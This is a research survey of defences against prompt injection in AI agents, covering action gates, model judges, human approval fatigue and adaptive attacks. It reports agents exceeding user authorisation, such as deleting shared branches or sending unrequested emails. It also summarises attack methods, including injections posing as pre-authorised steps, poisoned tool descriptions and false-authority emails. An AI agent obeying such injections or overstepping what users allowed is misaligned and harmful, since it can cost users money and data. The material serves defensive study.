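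Two of the defences try to make the user's request stand out, one with special markers and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive one. PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text, did better than the other filters, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

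People did at least as well as the automated methods. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared them with an automated search on some of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

Eleven of the twelve defences worked on text or inside the model. The twelfth, MELON, checks tool calls. It runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and if the same call appears in both runs, it flags the call as prompted by something in the content. The attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker did. MELON isn't an action gate either, because it uses the calls to detect an injection and has no policy on which calls may run.

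These results therefore aren't evidence that gates fail, but they mean that Progent's 1.0% against a fixed attack could be as misleading as the 1% for special markers turned out to be.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack written to target the language model that revises Progent's rules. The injection presented the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorized, to try to get the model to permit it.

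The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which also wrote Progent's rules. The researchers used three AgentDojo suites and left out travel, where the small model got stuck in long loops. They took the first eight user tasks from each suite, paired each with every attacker goal, and ran the study three times.

| Suite | Attack success, no gate | With Progent, fixed attack | With Progent, adaptive attack |
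|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one even though it targeted a known weak point. The researchers suspect that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the attack's instruction less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. If so, the gate may have had fewer malicious proposals to stop. Running the adaptive attack on an agent without Progent would have settled the question, but the study didn't include that test.

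The Slack suite is also small. It has 40 cases, from eight user tasks and five attacker goals, so the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% amounts to fewer than three attacks per run. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases, so they don't show how Progent would do on other tasks.

The undefended agent read the injections in the workspace suite but ignored them, apparently because its tasks only involved reading and summarizing, so the suite doesn't help the comparison. Without its zeros, the three means would rise to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

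Progent also stopped a lot of legitimate work. Under the fixed attack, the share of user tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The rate didn't change in banking, but it fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% in workspace.

Shi and colleagues had already attacked Progent's rule-writing model themselves, using GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. The new study by Narisetty and colleagues is consistent with that, but they tested only one handwritten template and no attack that reaches its goal using only calls the rules already allow. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools around this kind of gate, and they call their results preliminary.

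### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the adaptive attack to compare many defences on equal terms. A language model rewrites the injection over six rounds. After each round it receives only the number of test cases in which the injection succeeded, with no information about which defence is in place. A real attacker could get similar feedback by counting incoming payments. The same text has to work across several user requests, because an attacker who plants an injection doesn't know what the next user will ask.

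The researchers tested ten defences with five models on three AgentDojo suites, leaving out workspace. They also tested nine of the ten with two models on three suites from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark. The table shows some of the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini. Of the defences in the table, DRIFT plans the agent's calls from the user's request and has a model judge any departure from the plan, while ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content.

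| Defence | Type | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

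PIGuard had looked perfect against the fixed attack. The four defences that limit actions held up much better, with adaptive attack success of 9.0% or less for every model on AgentDojo. DRIFT was the weakest of the four in that its attack success rate more than doubled under the adaptive attack with all three models in the main comparison. Ma and colleagues attribute this to DRIFT's reliance on a model for judgments during the run.

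Some adaptive rates in the table are lower than the fixed ones. This can happen because the researchers required the search to return a new text even if an old one had worked better. A real attacker could use whichever text worked best, so Progent's rate here would be at least 8.2% against one.

The test was also somewhat lenient on Progent and DRIFT. To save money, the researchers ran the search for injections against versions in which a cheaper model did the planning or rule-writing, then scored the results against versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who practised on the GPT-4o versions might do better.

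A more resistant model left few attacks for a gate to stop. AutoDojo's injections succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in seven of 389 cases (1.8%), and in two (0.5%) with Progent.

### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. In the merchant's case, "refund 40 dollars on order 1042" would be fully specified. "Pay the supplier's invoice" names the action but leaves the amount and the account to the invoice. "Do what the supplier's email asks" leaves the action unspecified too.

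The vaguest requests were the most vulnerable. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 43.3% of fully specified tasks, 63.9% of tasks with open details, and 87.5% of tasks with an open action. Filters didn't remove the problem. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 17.3% on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on tasks with an open action. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document says, an injection can read like an ordinary part of the document, leaving a filter nothing unusual to detect.

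Progent mostly avoided this pattern. With GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.3% of open-action cases and 10.1% of open-detail cases. For many vague requests, its rules permitted only tools that read data, which would block an injected payment but also one the user wanted.

DeepSeek-v4-Flash was an exception. With Progent in place, adaptive attacks on that agent succeeded in 20.8% of open-action cases, compared with 3.1% of fully specified ones. The higher figure represents 5 of 24 cases, and all 24 come from four user tasks. AgentDojo has too few vague requests to show how well a gate handles them.

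### AgentDyn

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, 12 of them with an open action, covering work on GitHub, shopping and everyday errands. Progent had reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it blocked most of the tasks the models could complete without it. In Ma and colleagues' runs without attacks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell from 36.7% to 1.7%.

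Even with so much work blocked, the fixed attack still succeeded in 15.2% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 7.1% with Gemini. In the suite of everyday errands, the GPT-4o-mini agent protected by Progent completed 5% of user tasks in runs without attacks and carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of runs with one, so the rules evidently blocked some legitimate actions while allowing some harmful ones.

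AgentDyn's developers also tested CaMeL, and according to Ma and colleagues it scored zero on every measure with every model. No attack succeeded, but the agents didn't complete any user tasks either. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL themselves because it needs an extensive set of policies for each suite. Narisetty and colleagues describe the benchmark's findings on Progent and CaMeL as problems of assigning the right policy and of blocking too much.

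ROPE kept most of its usefulness on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 43.3% of tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 2.9% of cases. Four of the six researchers behind AutoDojo also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

### ScopeGate and ClawGuard

Mellafe Zuvic mostly tested ScopeGate's decisions directly. ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared calls that the policy forbade, including ones with altered names, wrong data types and strange amounts. In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 made 40 attempts and received the gate's reasons for denying calls. Nine attempts were malformed, two were calls the policy permitted, and ScopeGate denied the other 29. It did not deny any of ten benign calls.

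The zeros for forbidden calls mainly show that the code works as intended. Better wording can't get an unlisted account past the gate, so an attacker has to find a bug like the NaN error in the early prototype. Forty attempts by one model is a short search for bugs. Ten benign calls are also too few to show how often ScopeGate would wrongly block benign calls. A gate that wrongly blocked one in ten would still allow all ten about a third of the time.

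In the simulated WhatsApp payment agent, ScopeGate denied every unauthorized payout that the two models proposed. But the test supplied a correct list of accounts, so it couldn't reveal mistakes in writing the policy.

ClawGuard's tests include that step, because the agent's model writes the rules for each task. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt attacks from AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks inside the agent OpenClaw. They also ran three benchmarks that hide instructions in tool descriptions, tool responses or add-ons. GPT-5.4 then read the record of each run and judged whether the attack succeeded.

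With ClawGuard, none of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against any of the five models. But few attacks had succeeded without it. The worst undefended agent carried out 6 of 194, and two models carried out none. On InjecAgent, a set of 544 similar attacks, five still succeeded with DeepSeek-V3.2 and one with Qwen3.5 despite ClawGuard.

Attacks through tools and add-ons were harder to stop. On MCPTox, which plants instructions in tool descriptions, ClawGuard cut attack success from 66.4% to 16.4% with DeepSeek-V3.2, from 35.6% to 12.8% with GPT-5.4, and from 9.6% to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More than one attack in ten still succeeded with four of the five models.

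### Lost tasks, extra computing and approvals

The table puts the reported costs side by side. A point is one percentage point of user tasks completed.

| Gate | Lost tasks | Extra computing | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 3.5 to 10.6 points on AgentDojo, 35 to 40 on AgentDyn (Ma and colleagues) | About 15 times as many model calls (Narisetty and colleagues) | For 6% of rule updates (Shi and colleagues) |
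| CaMeL | 7 points with o3 (Narisetty and colleagues), 25 to 51 with five other models (Ma and colleagues) | About 2.8 times the tokens (Narisetty and colleagues) | No figure |
| ClawGuard | 13% of the tasks it would otherwise complete, or 5% with approvals (Zhao and colleagues) | About 5% more tokens | Up to three per task for the lower loss |
| ScopeGate | No figure | No model calls for its decisions (Mellafe Zuvic) | No figure |

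CaMeL's loss seems to depend heavily on the model. The model has to write a correct program before it sees any data, and o3 is probably better at that than the cheaper models that Ma and colleagues used. They also left out the workspace suite, so the two sets of tasks differ. Smaller differences may be noise, because Ma and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Progent's loss of 3.5 points with GPT-4o-mini amounts to two of the 57 user tasks.

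Progent makes extra model calls to write its rules and update them as the agent works. ClawGuard writes its rules once, at the start, which helps explain its much lower overhead.

Zhao and colleagues measured ClawGuard's security and its lower loss of tasks under different conditions. They denied every request for approval in the security tests, but for the 5% task loss they assumed a user who approves up to three legitimate requests per task. They didn't measure how many attacks would succeed with a user who approves requests and sometimes makes a mistake. Web tasks had the largest loss without approvals, at 21.5%, compared with 5.1% for fixing software.

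Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these overstate the drawbacks of gates. The undefended agent in a benchmark never asks for approval, whereas products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before consequential actions. A gate that recognizes safe calls would spare the user many of those questions. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, averaged over five runs. FIDES, which asks only when a call fails its label check, needed 18.8 and completed a similar share of tasks.

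They then tried to reduce the number further through better planning. The model in FIDES isn't given the gate's rules, so it may open an untrusted email unnecessarily, and its next payment will then require approval. Their agent, Prudentia, receives the rules along with the tool descriptions. Before it opens untrusted text, it must give a reason and list the calls it expects to make afterward. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, or go ahead without asking if no consequential call will follow.

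With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed fewer approvals than FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Those AgentDojo runs contained no attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one. They also count approvals only for tasks the agent completed. In most of the failed runs, the agent kept repeating calls that the gate rejected, so a real user would see more requests than these figures include.

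### Why the results don't add up to a ranking

Three teams have run Progent on AgentDojo with a fixed attack, and their results differ a good deal.

| Study | Agent's model | Suites | No gate | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | All four | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Part of banking, Slack and workspace | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Banking, Slack and travel | 58.6% | 8.2% |

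Attack success fell by a factor of 40 in the first study, 6 in the second and 7 in the third. The studies used different agent models and different tasks, and Narisetty and colleagues also used a weaker model to write the rules. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

Comparing different gates is harder still, because their figures measure different things. AgentDojo counts malicious actions that an agent carried out. Where ScopeGate reports zero, it means the gate allowed none of the forbidden calls tested, whether or not a model would ever propose them. ClawGuard's attack figures depend on another model's judgment of each run. ScopeGate also started with a correct policy, while Progent and ClawGuard had to produce theirs from the user's request, and many of their errors arose in that step.

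Ma and colleagues ran the closest thing to a fair comparison, testing four defences that limit actions on the same tasks, models and style of attack. CaMeL allowed the fewest attacks overall, but it also lost the most user tasks with four of the five models.

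## Can a language model or a person do the checking?

Fixed rules can compare numbers and names, but they can't determine whether a customer's email describes a broken lamp or a change of mind. Companies also tend to write their policies in prose, for employees to interpret. Language models and people can read the email and the policy, so designers have tried using them for the judgments that fixed rules can't make.

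Users' requests need interpretation too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident the company logged with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a project), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A list of permitted commands can allow or forbid deletion, but it can't show what the user meant.

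### PlanGuard

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use a model as judge only where exact matching gives no answer:

1. An isolated planner, a language model that reads the user's request and the tool definitions but no outside content, lists the tool calls the task should need.
2. Software compares each call the agent proposes with this list. An exact match runs.
3. If the tool isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call.
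4. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" for "last_week", or changes what the user asked for.

PlanGuard cut attack success from 72.8% to zero across all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in every role. The agent was told to obey commands in tool results, so that the model's own resistance to injection wouldn't hide PlanGuard's effect.

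Exact matching without the judge also scored zero, but it wrongly blocked 27% of harmless calls in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the judge let more legitimate work through, cutting those rates to 1.0% and 3.3%. The test shows little about how well the judge resists attack, because InjecAgent's attacks have their own set of tools, and the block on unlisted tools probably stopped most of them before they reached the judge.

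Gong and Deng argue that the judge would be hard to mislead, since an attacker would have to fit the text into an argument with a strict format, such as a date. They didn't test this, and an email's body has no strict format. The judge also reads the agent's stated reasons, which an injection can influence. Gong and Deng acknowledge that the planner, like other gates that work from the user's request, can't determine the right account when the request is "Pay the bill in the email".

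### A policy turned into questions

*Think Before You Act* (2026), from October, describes JevAct, a checker for agents that work under a written policy. Before deployment, a language model reads the policy and prepares three things for each tool that changes a record:

- yes/no questions, such as whether the user asked for this cancellation
- a logical rule that combines the answers
- code that works out facts from the records, such as the hours since a booking.

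An airline's policy produced 86 questions for six tools. When the agent proposes a change, the code looks for violations and a decision model answers the questions by giving a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. It sends the call back with reasons if the code finds a violation or the answers fail the rule.

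The agent can revise the call twice, and then the next proposal runs unchecked. This keeps the checker from blocking an honest agent forever, but it breaks complete mediation, because a forbidden call can run if the agent keeps proposing it.

The tests measured reliability and included no attacker. On 114 simulated telecom support tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all eight models, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. On 50 airline tasks, four of six models improved by the same measure and two got worse.

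Another airline test measured JevAct's questions and code separately. GPT-4.1 completed 50% of tasks without JevAct, 57% with only the questions, 68% with only the code and 72% with both. Ordinary code seems to have produced most of the improvement, but each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The decision model also missed most incorrect calls. In a set of 260 labeled airline calls, it caught 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones. Of the incorrect calls, 42 broke none of the rules that the questions checked, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer had asked for.

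### Does the call fit the task?

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) gives the model the broader job of judging whether a proposed call is consistent with a description of the task. The model answers "allow" if it is and "block" if it isn't. This avoids translating a policy, but the decision depends entirely on the model's judgment.

Ge tested five models as judges on 1,081 prepared calls in Chinese and in machine-translated English. The judges blocked 93.0% to 98.5% of the calls that came from injections or poisoned documents, but also 3.2% to 37.7% of harmless calls. Malicious add-ons were harder to catch because they do the requested job and something extra.

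Having a second model review the first one's blocks reduced false alarms to between 1.9% and 6.7%, while the pair still caught about 92% of attacks. Even rates like these cause trouble when attacks are rare. If I is the share of malicious calls the judge blocks, F the share of harmless calls it blocks and p the share of all calls that are malicious, then

Share of blocks that stop an attack = I × p / (I × p + F × (1 − p))

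Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are malicious. At GPT-4o-mini's detection and false-alarm rates in Chinese, the judge would block 93 of them, along with about 317 harmless calls. Only 23% of its blocks would stop an attack, so a person reviewing them would mostly find false alarms.

Ge's main test also used fixed attacks. On 30 new samples written to evade the judges, the three judges tested caught only 50% to 63%.

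### Two kinds of error

A judge can allow a forbidden action, which is a fail-open error, or block a permitted one, which is a fail-closed error. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) measured both in seven open-weight models. Five were decision models much smaller than the one in JevAct, and the other two were an ordinary language model in two sizes. The models screened messages for prompt injections, jailbreaks and toxic content. Their accuracy on unaltered inputs ranged from 36% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

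The results for injection screening show why one accuracy figure isn't enough:

| Model | Accuracy | Fail-open rate | Fail-closed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 60.8% | 76.8% | 1.5% |
| RLCD | 71.7% | 45.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.7% | 0.7% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B let almost no injections through, but only because it blocked nearly everything. LAYA-TD did better than chance overall but let through about three quarters of the injections. A merchant couldn't tell from accuracy alone which mistake to expect.

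These are small models, and most of the messages they read were unlike tool calls, so larger judges may do much better. Azizi and colleagues also found that attackers could make such models allow forbidden actions, and that none of the tested defences was reliable. On the study's six policies for tool calls, ordinary code was right every time once it had the relevant values. This was guaranteed because the same values determined the correct answers, but it does mean that a gate with those values doesn't need a model.

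### What the judge reads

An attacker's text can influence a judge that reads it, just as it can influence the agent the judge checks. Adaptive attacks have already defeated many models that screen text. Designers can reduce the risk by limiting what the judge reads.

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval prompts with checks by a model. Fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits inside the project. The model then checks the remaining calls quickly and gives any it flags a second, slower check. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results, where injections usually arrive, and the agent's explanations, which could lead the model to a bad decision. An attacker can still influence a call's arguments. Without the tool results, the model also can't check whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up.

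In Anthropic's first published tests, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

An outside study found much higher miss rates. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three products on tasks such as canceling jobs and restarting services, and on injection cases from AgentDojo.

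| Product | Unauthorized actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |

Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the table can't be used to rank them. The tasks probably explain much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's. Restarting a service, for example, is an ordinary command, and the checker has to work out whether the user authorized it for that particular service. The checkers do better when the authorized scope is explicit, which is the finding in the paper's title.

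### What a person sees and approves

A person can know things that aren't in any record, such as whether the merchant has changed banks. But the approval request has to show the action's consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a request to run a script, for example, authorizes whatever code the script contains.

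The merchant would have the same difficulty with a prompt that shows only `update_payout_account` and a string of digits. A better prompt would show the current account beside the new one, with a note that the new number came from a stranger's email.

A user who approves a tool rather than a single call also approves calls they have never seen, and coding agents make such broad approvals easy to give. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with checks off.

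Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. A gate that learned from a tired merchant's clicks would make rules from approvals the merchant gave without paying attention. They also recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, since an agent told only "no" may try another route to the same result.

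### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most permission requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved.

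The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a merchant guarding real money. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing the prompts with its own model. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with repeated requests wearing down attention.

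Developers report similar habits. In a survey of 203 users of coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of the rest), and a clear difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

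Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that the changes give people something concrete to check.

Experience may also make reviewers less critical. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience, while approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period. The paper treats this as only suggestive evidence of habituation, because reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good.

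### Rules written by users

Asking people to set rules in advance might avoid the fatigue. Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group allowed or denied each action individually. A second saw only the actions that a model referred to them. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before starting.

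The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest of the seven unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action and 54% for the group with the model. Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Because these actions were plausible favours rather than attacks, the study measures how firmly people hold an agent to its task, not how well they spot fraud.

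The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model could have refused actions outright, it would have blocked all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the task required.

### Adding to fixed rules or replacing them

How much a mistaken approval matters depends on what else can stop the call.

| Arrangement | If the model or person wrongly approves |
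|---|---|
| The fixed rules and the reviewer must both allow the call | The fixed rules still apply |
| The reviewer decides only what the rules leave open, as in PlanGuard | Tools outside the list stay blocked, but a listed tool may get harmful arguments |
| The reviewer can override a refusal | The rule gives no protection for that call |
| The reviewer decides alone | Any call can run |

In the first arrangement, a misled judge can allow only what the fixed rules would have allowed anyway. It can still block legitimate refunds, so the merchant gets more protection but also more refusals. PlanGuard's judge reduces refusals by allowing legitimate calls that exact matching would reject, but this gives up some protection.

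A second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected six of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People probably add more when they know something the model doesn't. The merchant could let a model hold suspicious refunds below the fixed ceiling, and confirm new payout accounts in person. If the merchant changes banks once in five years, these confirmations will be too rare to become routine.

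## What harm passes through a gate that checks every action?

A customer emails a merchant, falsely claiming that a 40-dollar lamp arrived broken. The merchant's gate allows the refund because the order exists, the amount matches the price and the refund is below the ceiling. The email contains a lie but no prompt injection, and a human clerk who read it might have paid too.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security (preventing actions that the user or the situation doesn't permit) from overall safety (preventing every harmful outcome). They claim only authorization security for their gate, so if a user is allowed to send emails, the gate won't stop harmful ones.

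### Harm within permissions

Small permitted actions can add up to a large loss. If a gate allows refunds of up to 200 dollars each, fifty false refunds of 150 dollars would cost the merchant 7,500 dollars. *Trident* (2026), a design for agents whose tasks depend on outside content, uses policies that take earlier calls into account, so they can limit the number of calls or their total value. A daily limit of 500 dollars would stop the fourth false refund, but it would also stop genuine refunds on a busy day.

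Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, found a similar problem with consent to share information. In 22 of 60 runs, a test agent took steps that each passed a check but together went beyond what the user had agreed to. A guard that tracked the combination of steps eliminated these failures, while one that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference.

Limits like these help only if someone thinks to include them in the policy. *Agenra* (2026), a paper on a language for writing agent policies, warns that a gate can't enforce a requirement missing from its policy.

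Other harmful actions differ from legitimate ones only in their content. *Sapien* (2026) describes a gate that writes rules for each task, including the order in which calls may happen. To test it, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, then checked whether any permitted series of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks based on AgentDojo, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the researchers chose goals that used the same tools as the user's task, and Sapien blocked only 64.6% of 212 attacks.

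More than four fifths of the attacks that got through on each benchmark depended on meaning, which fixed rules couldn't check. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation. The agent has to write the file either way, so a rule about the tool and the file's location can't distinguish honest feedback from altered feedback. These are worst-case results because the researchers assumed that every model-based check on untrusted text would fail.

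An attacker can also change one detail and leave the rest of the task alone. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 test tasks of this kind. In some of them, the agent looks up how to install a software add-on, and the top answer on a forum links to a malicious copy. The agent does what the user asked, but with the attacker's link.

When a payment to a fraudster passes every check, someone has to bear the loss. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, asks who should bear it when the fraudster has tricked an agent, and argues that regulation has not caught up.

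### Tasks that have to act on outside content

Suppose a user asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. A gate can limit the agent to adding events to that one calendar and forbid it to invite anyone else. But the task requires the email to determine whether an event is added and at what time, so a stranger can get an invented meeting into the calendar without breaking a rule.

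Narisetty and colleagues use this example and call such tasks the deepest open problem for gates. In June 2026, they wrote that nobody had a principled account of which of these tasks a gate can secure. The usual remedy is to ask the user to approve each action, but attackers can mislead users too.

*Trident* partly provides such an account by sorting requests according to how much they leave to outside content, as Ma and colleagues did for AgentDojo. When the request is "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always separate the user's intent from an attacker's, because the user has adopted whatever the email says. *Sapien* makes the same point about a to-do list on a web page, where an attacker who can edit the list can add a task without a prompt injection.

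Trident mainly targets requests that leave only part of the plan open. In its main example, a user asks the agent to handle a caterer's email about a team event, including an invoice. The planning model never reads the email. A quarantined model, like the one in FIDES, reads it and gives the planning model answers from a fixed set, such as which of three approved vendors sent the invoice. Trusted software measures how much information each answer could reveal, which is log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits for a choice among three. It also counts feedback an attacker could influence, such as whether a call succeeded, and stops the agent when the information budget runs out.

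If the budgets total b bits and everything else stays fixed, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action. The researchers checked the proof of this limit by computer, but the limit is loose. The median run in their main test used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for feedback, a total that allows almost 17 million courses of action. They had also set the budgets too high to take effect, so the protection in their main results came from the policy, user approvals and hiding the text.

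For the caterer's payment, Trident takes the account number from the company's own vendor records, so a false one in the email fails. But there is no trusted record of what the caterer is owed, so the policy can only cap the amount, at 5,000 dollars in the example. An inflated invoice below the cap would pass.

The researchers tested Trident on 45 tasks. In 43 of them, the content containing the injection determined part of the plan. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 68.1% of the time. With Trident, attacks on any of four models succeeded at most 4.8% of the time, even when a simulated user approved every request. None succeeded when the simulated user refused every approval request that showed the attacker's call. But on the 18 tasks where the user's request narrowed the subject and the email determined which actions to take, Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked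 runs.

CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, let no attack through on the same benchmark, but with GPT-4.1 it completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted content.

### Emails that differ in one clause

An email can also make a false claim about permission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, studied such claims with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One version claimed that somebody had already authorized the assistant to reply, while the other had a neutral clause, such as one saying that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used the phrases that injection filters usually look for.

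They tested how well two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, separated the two versions of the emails. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen email with the claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. This is unsurprising, since the filters process only the email and have no information about what the user has authorized. The results show that a filter for malicious wording is the wrong tool for judging claims of authority.

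The researchers then gave two models an email tool and one of two user requests. In one, the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant shouldn't send anything. In the other, the user asked it to reply. SecAlign is a version of Llama that Meta's researchers trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | User's request | Sent an email, neutral clause | Sent an email, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
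| Llama 3.3 70B | Summarize | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign 70B | Summarize | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reply | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | Reply | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim raised the rate of unauthorized emails by only three or four percentage points. Most of the unauthorized emails occurred without it, because both models often replied when the user had asked only for a summary. The assistant's standing instructions probably contributed, since they told it to send emails without asking when it judged this appropriate. The test also covered only two related models, so it provides little evidence about newer ones.

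SecAlign's training also made the model less likely to warn the user about injections. On 4,300 conventional injections, neither model sent an email, but SecAlign warned the user about 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original Llama.

### Misrepresenting the context

Stronger models resisted the fixed emails but not adaptive ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to another copy acting as the assistant. The user had again asked for something that didn't involve sending email. The attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions and received feedback after each failure. It got three series of up to 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios.

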